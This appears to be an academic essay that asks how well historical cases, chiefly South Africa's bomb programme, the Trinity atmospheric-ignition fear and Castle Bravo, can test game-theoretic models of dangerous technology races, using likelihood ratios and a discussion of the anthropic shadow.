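Emery-Xu and colleagues write that in South Africa "a race was avoided", despite the government's hostile relations with both superpowers. They do not say which competitor was only slightly ahead. The superpowers had been building nuclear weapons for decades, and South Africa was far ahead of its neighbours, so the gap was not small in either comparison.

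The coding may be based partly on a factual error. The article describes the device that South Africa assembled in 1979 as the country's first thermonuclear weapon, a type that gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, reports that every completed device was a simple gun-type weapon. A gun-type weapon, like the Hiroshima bomb, fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another, and the combined mass explodes by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Kelley was the only member of the 1993 inspection team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with clearance to examine the designs.

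Other records support his account. Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, cite an American intelligence report that South Africa told its scientists in 1973 to develop thermonuclear designs, and they list studies of the technology in the later work of Armscor, the state arms company. But they don't record that any thermonuclear device was built, and they report that President P. W. Botha confirmed a limit of seven fission devices in September 1985. The 1979 device was not a usable weapon. South African scientists had designed it for an underground test, and Armscor later judged that it might fail to explode when intended or might explode by accident.

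The error matters because thermonuclear weapons would have put South Africa fairly close to the leaders in 1979, while a single gun-type device relied on an idea from 1945. If the gap was large and the programme private, South Africa belongs in the cell where the model predicts high risk, so its low rating would count against the model.

Even the label "private" is open to dispute. A Soviet satellite found the test site in the Kalahari Desert on 30 July 1977, and Moscow alerted Washington the following month. Pabian, in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, calls the programme extremely covert but "highly-suspected". In the preface to Kelley's study, Dan Smith, the director of the institute that published it, writes that most analysts in the 1980s assumed the programme existed. If a researcher decides that the gap was large and that everyone knew it, South Africa falls in the low-risk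 cell alongside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and supports the model again. The same programme can therefore count for the model, count against it or be irrelevant to it, depending on these two coding decisions.

The evidence of South Africa's caution is much stronger than the article needed. According to Kelley, workers kept the front and back halves of each weapon in separate vaults, and it took four authorised people to open both and assemble a working device. Around 1982, a military trial with a dummy weapon showed that the bomb's mechanism was unsafe. Armscor then completed no devices until 1988, while its engineers corrected the fault. This looks like safety effort in the model's sense, because the country delayed new weapons for six years to make them safer.

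A researcher using other sources could easily have missed the delay. Barletta and Ellington report that South Africa's arsenal grew by about one device every 18 months from 1982. Kelley considers such averages meaningless, because the country produced nothing for about six years and then finished four devices between June 1988 and March 1989. He had seen the build records for each device, but the IAEA later lost most of its files on the visits, and he had to reconstruct part of the story from memory.

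The reason for the delay is less clear. South Africa was losing ground in Angola in the mid-1980s, so a government that expected the bomb to save it would have been in a hurry, but Kelley concludes that nuclear weapons were not vital to the war effort. He also describes an organisation with little military support and too few physicists. The engineer in charge of final assembly believed that workers had to bring the uranium pieces together slowly to avoid an accident, although speed poses no danger when the combined mass is known to be too small for a chain reaction. Some of the six years may therefore reflect inexperience rather than a decision to put safety first.

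The case is most useful as a baseline, because it shows how a weapons programme behaved when nobody was racing it. For the same reason, it cannot show that secrecy makes a close race safer.

### How the cases were chosen

Political scientists have a well-known rule against choosing cases by their outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases selected without regard to outcome, and reached different conclusions each time.

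This could happen with technology races. Suppose there were 100 rivalries over dangerous technologies, 70 with a small gap between the rivals and 30 with a large one. A fifth of each group became reckless, so the gap made no difference. A historian who studied only the 20 reckless rivalries would find a small gap in 14 of them, or 70%, and might conclude that close races cause recklessness. But 56 of the 80 careful rivalries, also 70%, had a small gap too.

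The grid of Emery-Xu and colleagues avoids this mistake because it has two cases rated high and two rated low. But the researchers could see both the conditions and the outcome when they chose each case, and they give no rule for the choice. Suppose the model has no predictive value and each outcome is a coin toss. If someone drew one case at random for each cell, all four would fit the model about 6% of the time. If someone had five candidates for each cell and chose one that fitted whenever possible, all four would fit 88% of the time. This does not require dishonesty, since an author who wants a clear example will naturally think of one that fits.

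Cases selected by outcome are still useful for developing a theory. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* treats building a theory and testing one as separate aims, and calls for reconsidering the rule against selecting cases this way. A researcher who wants to know what a model should include may learn most from a case with a striking outcome. However, Collier and Mahoney (1996) argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that qualitative researchers should worry about selection bias even if they do not care whether their findings generalise beyond the chosen cases.

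The well-known cases are also a skewed sample. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that electricity, the car and the computer made a few inventors and companies rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and that every developed country now has all three. It argues that people remember the race for the atomic bomb because a country either had the bomb or didn't, whereas a country without stealth bombers just had slightly worse aircraft. The essay is a polemic about AI policy and its history is brief, but its point about memory is plausible. If it is right, historians who start from famous races will mostly find contests in which coming second was much worse than coming first. Contest models assume the same gap, so the famous cases will make that assumption look more typical than it is.

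A sample of races also leaves out everyone who stayed away. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. Their model takes entry into the race as given, and they suggest that a future version could let states decide whether to enter. This is an important gap, because staying out is the most complete precaution a state can take. (Any race that ended in global catastrophe would also be missing, for a different reason.)

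A fairer sample would start with a list compiled without the model in mind, such as every type of weapon that both superpowers developed between 1945 and 1970. One group of researchers could code the gap between the two sides and what each knew about it. Another group, without seeing those codes, could record which precautions each side took or dropped. Most of the cases would be obscure and many of the records would be thin, but a successful prediction would be much stronger evidence for the model than one from a grid of hand-picked examples.

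### What four successes are worth

How far should four successful predictions move somebody who started out undecided? The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose that the model gave each observed outcome a probability of 80%, and that a rival explanation gave it 50%. The likelihood ratio for each case is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If the cases are independent, the ratios multiply:

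1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 6.55

Odds of 1 to 1 become 6.55 to 1, so the probability that the model is the better explanation rises from 50% to about 87%.

But the four cases are probably not independent. The missile race and the space race involved the same two governments at the same time. Sputnik went up in October 1957, the same month Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production. If general alarm about Soviet technology made the United States hurry in one race, it would have done so in the other. The other two cases also overlap, because South Africa stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1991 and faced pressure from the superpowers that supported the treaty. If each pair counts as one case, the combined ratio is 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 and the probability rises only to about 72%.

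The same method shows the effect of the other problems. If South Africa is recoded as a failure, its likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, because the model gave the observed outcome only a 20% chance.

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent successes | 6.55 | 87% |
| Two independent successes | 2.56 | 72% |
| Three independent successes and one failure | 1.64 | 62% |
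| Four successes, each chosen from five candidates because it fitted | 1.13 | 53% |
| Four successes that a rival explanation predicts equally well | 1 | 50% |

In the fourth row, the reader knows only that a fitting case existed in every cell. That would be very likely whether or not the model was any good, so it is almost no evidence for the model.

The last row may be the most serious problem for the grid. A rival explanation that gives every outcome a 50% chance is a coin toss, and historians have better ones. One is that the superpowers hurried when they competed directly with each other, while weaker states under foreign pressure did not. This explanation leaves out information and the size of the gap, yet it fits all four cells. To distinguish it from the model, researchers would need a case where the two predict different outcomes, such as one in which a superpower took more care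 after discovering that the other was far behind.

### Why a larger sample may not settle the matter

A larger sample would reduce the influence of any one case, but researchers would still have to agree on what counts as a race. Scholars of arms races and war have disagreed about this for decades. According to a literature summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, Wallace found in 1979 and 1982 that rapid accumulation of arms was positively correlated with the outbreak of war. Horn found in 1987 that brief periods of rapid arming did not raise the risk. In 1997, Sample reported that most arms races were associated with a higher probability of conflict, but not those that involved nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals.

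These findings can all be correct if they concern different things. Counting every sharp rise in military spending as an arms race includes the brief episodes that Horn found harmless, while requiring a long build-up excludes them. Sample's exceptions matter especially for contest models because the researchers who build them are often interested in nuclear weapons and bitter rivals, and an accurate average over all arms races could still mislead them about those cases.

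How researchers count wars can matter just as much. Suppose a data set contains 20 disputes between pairs of states that had been racing to arm, and 10 of them ended in war, a rate of 50%. Now suppose eight of those 10 wars were between different pairs of states in the same world war. Counting that world war only once leaves 13 disputes and three wars, so the rate falls to 23% even though the historical facts are the same. The eight pairs are not independent evidence, for the same reason that the missile and space races may not be.

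Even a perfect answer to this question would be only indirectly relevant to models of accidents. The outcome in these studies is war, but the models predict how much care competitors take. Two states could arm quickly and never fight, yet still come close to an accident that would harm them both.

### Many pieces of evidence in one case

Supporters of process tracing reply that a case is more than a single observation. Minutes, budgets, letters and test reports can each provide evidence for one explanation over another, so a well-documented case may be worth more than a dozen summaries. Under the right conditions, they are mathematically right.

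Suppose a historian finds minutes in which officials reject a safety test because the rival would get ahead. Such minutes might turn up 30% of the time if fear of the rival drove the decision, since many such conversations leave no record, and 3% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so this one document would raise the probability that fear drove the decision from 50% to 91%. That is a larger increase than the four successes in the grid could produce, even if they were independent. If the historian finds no such minutes, the probability falls only from 50% to 42%, because they would probably not turn up even if fear did drive the decision.

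Other evidence is more useful when it is missing. If a government was racing, its files should almost always mention a rival it feared. Suppose historians would find such references 95% of the time if there was a race and 50% of the time if there was not. If the chance of a race was 50% before the search, finding them raises it only to 66%, because governments often discuss rivals they are not racing. If a thorough search of a complete archive finds none, the chance falls to 9%.

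This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent documents, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise an even chance to 99%. If the second was copied from the first, it adds nothing, and the two together raise the chance only to 91%. Memoirs often cause this problem, because retired officials read each other's books. Historians should also decide how likely each document would be under each explanation before they look for it. Otherwise they can claim that their preferred explanation required almost anything they find.

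The conclusions a case can support also depend on which records survive. Barletta and Ellington report that South African officials destroyed the last documents on nuclear policy-making on 24 March 1993, the day President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament. The absence of a paper about a feared rival is therefore weak evidence of what ministers thought. South Africa did keep a box of technical records for each device, so there is much better evidence about when engineers stopped and started work than about why.

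Even rich evidence cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same things. In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) drew on dozens of interviews with nuclear policymakers to compare three explanations of why South Africa built nuclear weapons and gave them up: security, organisational politics, and international pressure combined with the government's sensitivity to it. The timing of the main decisions fitted the security explanation, but the confusion over what the weapons were for did not. Some evidence from the decision-making process supported organisational politics, although politicians had made the decisive choices. Liberman found partial support for all three explanations and concluded that the case was not a critical test, because their predictions were weak and overlapped. In terms of the earlier calculation, many of his likelihood ratios were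 close to 1, so their product is not large.

Process tracing is most useful for testing contest models when a state had to choose between speed and a specific precaution, and when the competing explanations imply different reasons for the choice. South Africa's six-year halt is an example. The government could easily have accepted such a delay if it had no race to lose, but probably not if it was afraid of losing one. This single case therefore provides fairly strong evidence about whether South Africa was racing.

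### Uses that need less evidence

Some people compare a new technology with the bomb for reasons other than testing a theory. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use nuclear history or strategy to draw lessons for governing AI. She found them by searching citation databases, preprints and the web, and by following references. She concludes that several uses of the analogy do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely similar.

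One use of historical cases is to borrow concepts from them. For example, some writers adapt mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack if both would be destroyed. In their version, each country could sabotage the other's AI projects, which would deter both from trying to dominate. This could describe the strategic situation around AI well or badly, regardless of what happened in the Cold War.

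A handful of cases can also widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. After 1945, American officials seriously proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear activities. The proposal failed, but it shows that a government with a monopoly on a powerful weapon can at least consider giving it up. One case is enough to establish that something is possible. Similarly, South Africa's separate vaults and long delay are enough to refute the claim that secret weapons programmes are always reckless.

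The third use, learning what to avoid, needs more evidence than Hatz implies. Her main example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. She reports that one study in her review blames its failure on Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. According to another, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI depends on which cause mattered most. If it was secrecy, governments should share more information before they negotiate, but if it was American dominance, more openness would not help unless the leading country also gave up some of its advantage. Hatz notes that researchers in this field recognise the problem of having only one case and no way to rerun history.

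Her sample is also limited. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations for AI, so the 43 works show how people use nuclear history once they have decided to draw lessons from it, but they can't be used to estimate how often those lessons turn out to be wrong.

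## Can historians tell how dangerous decision-makers thought the technology was?

A government that hurried a dangerous project may have known the risk and accepted it, or it may have seen no risk. Contest models treat these as different cases, so a historian who wants to test the models has to find out what officials believed. Historians can infer very little about those beliefs from a decision to go ahead.

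### Why a choice does not reveal a belief

Suppose that a successful project is worth 1 to a government, a catastrophe is worth 0 and waiting is worth 0.4. If the government thinks that the probability of a catastrophe is p, going ahead is worth 1 − p on average. It therefore goes ahead whenever

1 − p > 0.4, or p < 0.6

A government goes ahead whether it puts the danger at one in a million or one in two. The decision is equally probable under both beliefs (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it is not evidence for one over the other.

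The 60% limit depends on the value of waiting, which historians also have to estimate. If waiting is worth 0.9, the limit falls to 10%, and at 0.99 it falls to 1%. A decision to go ahead is therefore informative only if waiting was almost as good as success.

The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. If a rival would otherwise complete the same project and run the same risk, waiting is worth only 0.4 × (1 − p). Going ahead is worth 1 − p, which is more for any p below 100%, so a decision to go ahead is compatible with any belief about the risk short of certain disaster. In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision for a similar reason.

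### Teller's question

The best-documented case is the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American atomic bomb. They were discussing whether an atomic bomb could set off a much larger explosion in a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked what the bomb would do to the air.

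Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If fusion in hot air released energy faster than the air lost it, the surrounding air would heat up and fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the world.

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) contains the transcript of a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. According to Bethe, Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller accepted this very quickly, and that Oppenheimer did too when he returned. Ord gives a similar account, in which the danger appeared only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic.

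Emery-Xu and colleagues write instead that Teller privately urged the government to delay development so that physicists could do more calculations and tests, and that he and his colleagues stayed worried until after Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945. They present this as an example of the trade-off between safety and performance, and attribute the decision to continue to uncertainty about Germany's progress. If they are right, the case shows the mechanism of a contest model at work. On Bethe's account, however, the physicists had settled the matter in 1942, so they had no danger left to trade against speed.

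Bethe was there, but he was speaking 49 years later and got some details wrong. He thought Compton first spoke publicly about the episode in an interview in 1947 or 1948, but Horgan dates the interview to 1959. Bethe also said the interview brought the subject into the open literature, although he had published an article called "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?" in March 1946. He also knew how the test had turned out, which makes it easy to remember having been certain.

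### Papers from the 1940s

Documents written nearer the time are better evidence, but the ones historians usually cite also date from after the test. On 31 October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists' conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". The letter gives Emery-Xu and colleagues some support, but Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier by comparison.

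In August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They compared how fast nitrogen reactions would heat the air with how fast electrons in the hot air would radiate energy away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one calculation, they assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch. Even so, the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to their abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They also found that only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to the temperatures in question.

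"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" was more guarded than Bethe's later statements. The paper concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the air, but left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in "some other less simple mode". It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

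The report isn't direct evidence of what its authors believed 13 months earlier, before Trinity. But there is no obvious reason they would have been more confident then than after another year of work and several more explosions. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943, which would be much better evidence because they would have written it without knowing the result of the test.

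### Compton's three in a million

The best-known estimate of the danger comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about an interview with Compton. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball traces the figure to her article. He writes that, according to Buck, Compton decided to proceed only if calculations put the chance of vaporising the world below three in a million, and the physicists' estimate supposedly met this limit.

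In Horgan's account of the same article, Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds were "slightly less" than one in three million. This figure is about a ninth of the other one, and it is an estimate of the risk rather than a limit on how much risk Compton would accept.

Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. LA-602 supports him in one respect. In it, Konopinski and his colleagues calculated a ratio of energy losses to energy gains, and that ratio alone can't be converted into odds of three in a million.

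But Compton may still have had odds in mind. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying, so a manager may have feared the danger for years after the specialists had dismissed it. At least one specialist, Teller, also used probabilities. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, an archive of spoken memoirs, he mentioned an "assurance of one in a million", which later work raised to "one in many trillions".

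Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Many histories repeat Compton's best-known remark on the subject, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. They all rely on what Compton recalled more than a decade later, so they count as a single source.

If the limit of three in a million is genuine, Compton thought that waiting was worth 0.999997 on the scale used above. If waiting meant a certain and safe German victory, his enmity would be only 0.000003. In the basic race, a leader with an enmity that low takes every precaution unless the follower is almost exactly level. Compton's enmity would be so small because the bottom of the scale is the end of humanity, and even a Nazi victory, which he obviously did not think was a minor matter, is a small loss compared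 with that. A modeller who gives wartime rivals an enmity close to 1 therefore has to assume either a much smaller catastrophe or officials who cared much less about it than Compton said he did.

### Whose belief counts?

Contest models assign each competitor one perceived risk, but people in the American project perceived the risk differently. Bethe said that he never believed in the danger of ignition. Teller and Oppenheimer seem to have believed in it briefly, and Compton perhaps for years. None of them mentions telling Roosevelt or Truman in these accounts. A president who had never heard of the danger could not have weighed it against the threat from Germany, so his approval of the project would not show how much risk of ignition he would have accepted.

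Stories about the mood at Trinity don't settle the question either. Shortly before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said that this was a joke to relieve the tension, and that a few people may have accepted. The odds people accept are normally good evidence of what they believe, but these odds are worthless as evidence because nobody would have survived to collect if the atmosphere had caught fire.

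James Conant, a chemist who helped run the government's wartime research, wrote that the flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited, which people near him had joked about a few minutes earlier. Bethe, by contrast, said his only worry was that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail and spoil the explosion. Conant's fright shows that he remembered the idea, but not that he had thought it at all likely beforehand, and he had not done the calculations.

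### What Speer says Hitler heard

The German evidence is thinner. In his memoir *Inside the Third Reich* (1970), Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, writes that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could keep nuclear fission under control with absolute certainty, or whether it might continue as a chain reaction. Heisenberg gave no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star. Hitler also joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire, but said he would not live to see it.

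Ord takes this passage as evidence that German scientists worried about an uncontrolled reaction, but it supports only the weaker claim that Heisenberg did not give Speer, an architect by training, the guarantee he asked for. Heisenberg may have seen a real danger, or he may have been unwilling to promise absolute certainty about a machine that nobody had built.

The passage also doesn't show that fear of setting the planet on fire influenced German policy. Speer writes that his talks with the physicists confirmed Hitler's view that there was little to gain from the project. According to Nautilus, Germany never pursued the bomb with much conviction because its scientists doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war.

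Speer is also an unreliable witness. In her biography *Albert Speer* (1995), Gitta Sereny found that he had contradicted the first page of his memoir. He had written that his grandfather became a prosperous architect, but he told her that the same grandfather had left no money. If he was unreliable about his family, historians should be careful with his account of a conversation with Hitler from more than 25 years earlier.

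The memoir is still reasonable evidence that the idea of an unstoppable reaction reached the top of the German government, because Speer had little to gain by inventing it. It is weak evidence of what Hitler thought about the idea, because a joke about scientists setting fire to the globe doesn't show how likely he thought that was.

### When the calculation is wrong

In the ignition scare, some people perceived a danger that did not exist. The opposite happened on 1 March 1954, when the United States conducted Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Ord reports that physicists at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 5 megatons, or 350 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The actual yield was about three times their prediction.

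Other accounts give slightly different figures. Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* puts the prediction at about six megatons. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* cites an April 1954 newspaper report that gave an expected yield of four to six megatons and an actual yield of about fourteen. By any of these figures, the yield was more than twice the prediction.

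The error came from the fuel, which contained two isotopes of lithium. The physicists expected energy from lithium-6 but none from lithium-7, so they removed much of the lithium-7 before the test. According to Ord, the remaining lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The explosion contaminated a much larger area than planned and caused an international incident.

A historian who inferred people's beliefs from the actual danger would get both cases wrong. Castle Bravo's designers expected a yield of about five megatons, but the bomb produced 15. For a few days in 1942, Oppenheimer took the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, which had come up in discussion at Berkeley, seriously enough to travel across the country, though later calculations ruled it out.

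Ord also considers how far to trust such calculations. He credits the physicists with checking Teller's idea but thinks they did so in poor conditions. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists had strong reasons to want the bomb to be safe to build. He argues that the chance of a major error in the calculation should have been below 1%. Yet in 1954 physicists at the same laboratory made a serious error in a similar field, despite more years of work and better knowledge of fusion.

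A short calculation shows why the reliability of the argument matters so much. Suppose that there is no danger if the argument is sound, but a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that, if it does, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the air will burn. The overall risk is then

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

This probability is ten in a million, more than three times Compton's reported limit, even though the argument's conclusion is that there is no risk. Improving the physics in the argument would reduce this number only if it made a flaw less likely.

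Castle Bravo is weaker evidence of such flaws than it looks. Ord chose it because the prediction failed, and one famous failure does not show how often physicists at Los Alamos made mistakes. The Bravo designers were also trying to predict the yield as accurately as they could, while Konopinski and his colleagues exaggerated the danger on purpose, so an error of the same size might not have changed their answer. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the Bravo designers went wrong by dismissing a reaction that turned out to matter, and LA-602 acknowledges that it might have missed another way for the air to burn.

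*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, a newsletter essay, defends the physicists against Ord. It argues that they behaved responsibly by doing the calculations and reviewing them together, and that not checking would have been grossly negligent. Ord would agree that they were right to check, but he objects that everyone who did so belonged to the project. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, and that a "red team" could have made the strongest possible case against proceeding. Either team would also have helped later historians by producing written objections with dates.

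### What good evidence of belief looks like

Historians can sometimes infer how dangerous officials thought a technology was from whether they accepted a precaution that required some sacrifice. Suppose a safety review would remove the danger completely but delay a project enough to reduce its value from 1 to 0.95. Going ahead at once is worth 1 − p, where p is the probability of a disaster that leaves the project worth nothing. Officials who order the review must therefore think p is above 5%, and officials who refuse it must think p is below 5%. If records show that the officials who refused would have accepted the same review had it reduced the project's value by only 0.01, their estimate of p was between 1% and 5%.

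To use this method, historians also need to know what officials expected the review to achieve. If officials thought it would remove only half the danger, the cut-off would double to 10%, and they could have refused the review while still being quite afraid. It also matters how much a precaution would have set the project back. Teller had Konopinski work on the ignition problem, which took up some of one physicist's time. Even a very small fear would have justified that, so the decision is much less informative than a postponed test would have been.

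| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate dated before the decision | How likely its author thought the catastrophe was | The person who made the decision may never have read it |
| A costly precaution, accepted or refused | A lower or upper limit on the perceived danger | Officials may have had other reasons, such as security or money |
| Recorded dissent | That somebody raised the danger, and who heard about it | Dissenters may be unusual, or may exaggerate to get attention |
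| Insurance or evacuation plans | How large an accident officials were prepared for | No plan can protect anyone from a global catastrophe |

One good example of recorded dissent is a letter that Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter at high pressure, sent to Bethe in early 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test. Bridgman worried that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" was very weak. He seems to have been more concerned that the public would turn against science if it learned how little evidence there was that the test was safe. In March the director of Los Alamos forwarded Bridgman's views to General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project.

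This letter establishes more than most of the recollections about Trinity, because it shows that Groves, the head of the project, had received an objection from a respected physicist by a particular date, several months before the test. It does not show what Groves thought of the objection, and there is no clear sign that he changed anything as a result.

Evacuation plans would be most useful as evidence about accidents on the scale of Castle Bravo. Dated records of the area officials cleared before a test show how large an explosion they expected at the time, and if they cleared far more than the prediction required, they probably didn't fully trust it. The absence of such plans doesn't show whether officials took a danger like atmospheric ignition seriously, since there was nowhere to evacuate people to.

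### Which predictions need this evidence

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* and Tan's model both predict what competitors do when a catastrophe becomes more likely, so a historian can't test either without knowing whether the competitors thought the risk had risen.

The mechanism in the basic race also requires a leader that knew of the danger, so Castle Bravo is not an example of it. Its designers did not expect a 15-megaton explosion, so they did not accept one for the sake of speed.

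Predictions about the capability gap, enmity and information are easier to test. A historian doesn't need to know how dangerous officials thought the technology was to test whether a government took fewer precautions as its rival came closer, as long as the officials' view of the danger stayed about the same. That view can change during a race. Between 1942 and 1945, the American project grew enormously, and its physicists satisfied themselves that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they became less hesitant, either the race with Germany or Bethe's calculation about the atmosphere could explain it.

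## What does it show that no past race ended in global catastrophe?

No technology race has yet ended in a global catastrophe. This seems to count against any model that gives a high risk, such as the basic race, in which two bitter rivals who don't know their own capabilities run a 50% risk of disaster. How much it counts depends on how many past races there were and how similar they were. It may also depend on whether anybody would have survived to record a catastrophe.

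### What five safe races can rule out

If five independent races each carry a 45% risk of catastrophe, each has a 55% chance of ending safely, and the chance that all five do is 0.55^5, or about 0.05. A higher risk would make five safe endings even less likely, so five safe races are compatible, at the 95% level, with a risk of up to 45% per race. The true risk may be far lower, but five safe races are weak evidence that it is.

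| Independent races, all safe | Highest risk per race compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The absence of a global catastrophe in past races is fairly strong evidence against very high risks. If each of five races had carried a 50% risk, the chance that all of them ended safely would have been only 3%. But that chance is 33% if the risk per race was 20% and 95% if it was 1%, so the likelihood ratio between a 1% risk and a 20% risk is only about 3.

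Officials have sometimes worked with much smaller numbers. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1955 US Army report that set acceptable risks for accidental nuclear explosions. The limit was 1 in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb going off inside the United States and 1 in 125 a year for an atomic bomb. It would take about 373 years without an accidental explosion to show, at the 95% confidence level, that the Army had met even the looser limit.

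The calculation assumes that the races were independent, meaning that no common cause made all five safe or all five dangerous. Suppose instead that the leaders of the period were equally likely to have all been careful, with no risk in any race, or all careless, with a 90% risk in each. The average risk is still 45%, but the chance of five safe races rises from 5% to about 50%. The clean record would then be good evidence that these leaders were careful, but only weak evidence that a race between other governments would be safe.

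The calculation also assumes that every race was equally dangerous. If the risks differed, the 45% limit applies only to their average. One of the five could have carried a 95% risk if the other four carried none. A new technology could also be more dangerous than anything in the record.

Historians would first have to find five races that could have brought a shared catastrophe. Of the four cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, only the missile race meets that condition. A single safe race is compatible with a risk of up to 95%.

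### The anthropic shadow

These limits also assume that historians would know if a catastrophe had happened. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers can only find that their own species has survived, however frequent catastrophes are. This is supposed to create a bias in the historical record, called the anthropic shadow.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the bias with a simple model. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in a given period and Q the chance that it kills all observers. (In the paper itself, Q is the chance that observers survive.) Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets with P = 0.2 and Q = 0.9. Catastrophes strike 200 of them and kill everyone on 180. Observers remain on 820 planets, and only 20 of those planets have a catastrophe in their past. If the survivors pooled their records and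 took the frequency at face value, they would infer a risk of 20/820, or about 2.4%. That is too low by a factor of about 8. In general,

Inferred risk = (1 − Q)P / (1 − QP)

The error grows as catastrophes become deadlier. When Q is 1, survivors find no catastrophes in their past and infer a risk of zero, whatever the value of P. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the risk from events that would certainly wipe them out. They use this to criticise the physicists Hut and Rees, who argued that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived billions of years of more energetic collisions from cosmic rays.

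If the conclusion also holds for technology races, five safe races put no upper limit on how likely a race is to end in human extinction. But Ćirković and colleagues write mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and they say that deep history is generally little help in understanding dangers that people create.

### Counting survival as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but not the conclusion. The formula starts with a known risk and gives the record that survivors will probably have. Historians instead use a record to infer an unknown risk, so the fact that anybody survived is also evidence for them.

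An example with two possible risks shows the difference. The inhabitants of a planet look back over 41 periods and find exactly one catastrophe, which did not kill them all. They know that Q is 0.9 and want to know whether P is 20% or 1 in 41 (about 2.4%).

| | If P = 2.4% | If P = 20% | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 41 periods | 40% | 0.03% | The lower risk, by about 1,375 to 1 |
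| Chance that survivors find exactly one catastrophe | 9% | 37% | The higher risk, by about 4 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 3.7% | 0.011% | The lower risk, by about 340 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record this quiet is more typical of a dangerous planet than of a safe one. But the first row shows that almost nobody survives on the dangerous planets. Thomas argues that people who consider only the second row are neglecting the base rate. When the inhabitants take both rows into account, the risk that best fits their evidence is 2.4%, the frequency they observed. They would estimate the same chance of heads for a coin that landed heads once in 41 tosses.

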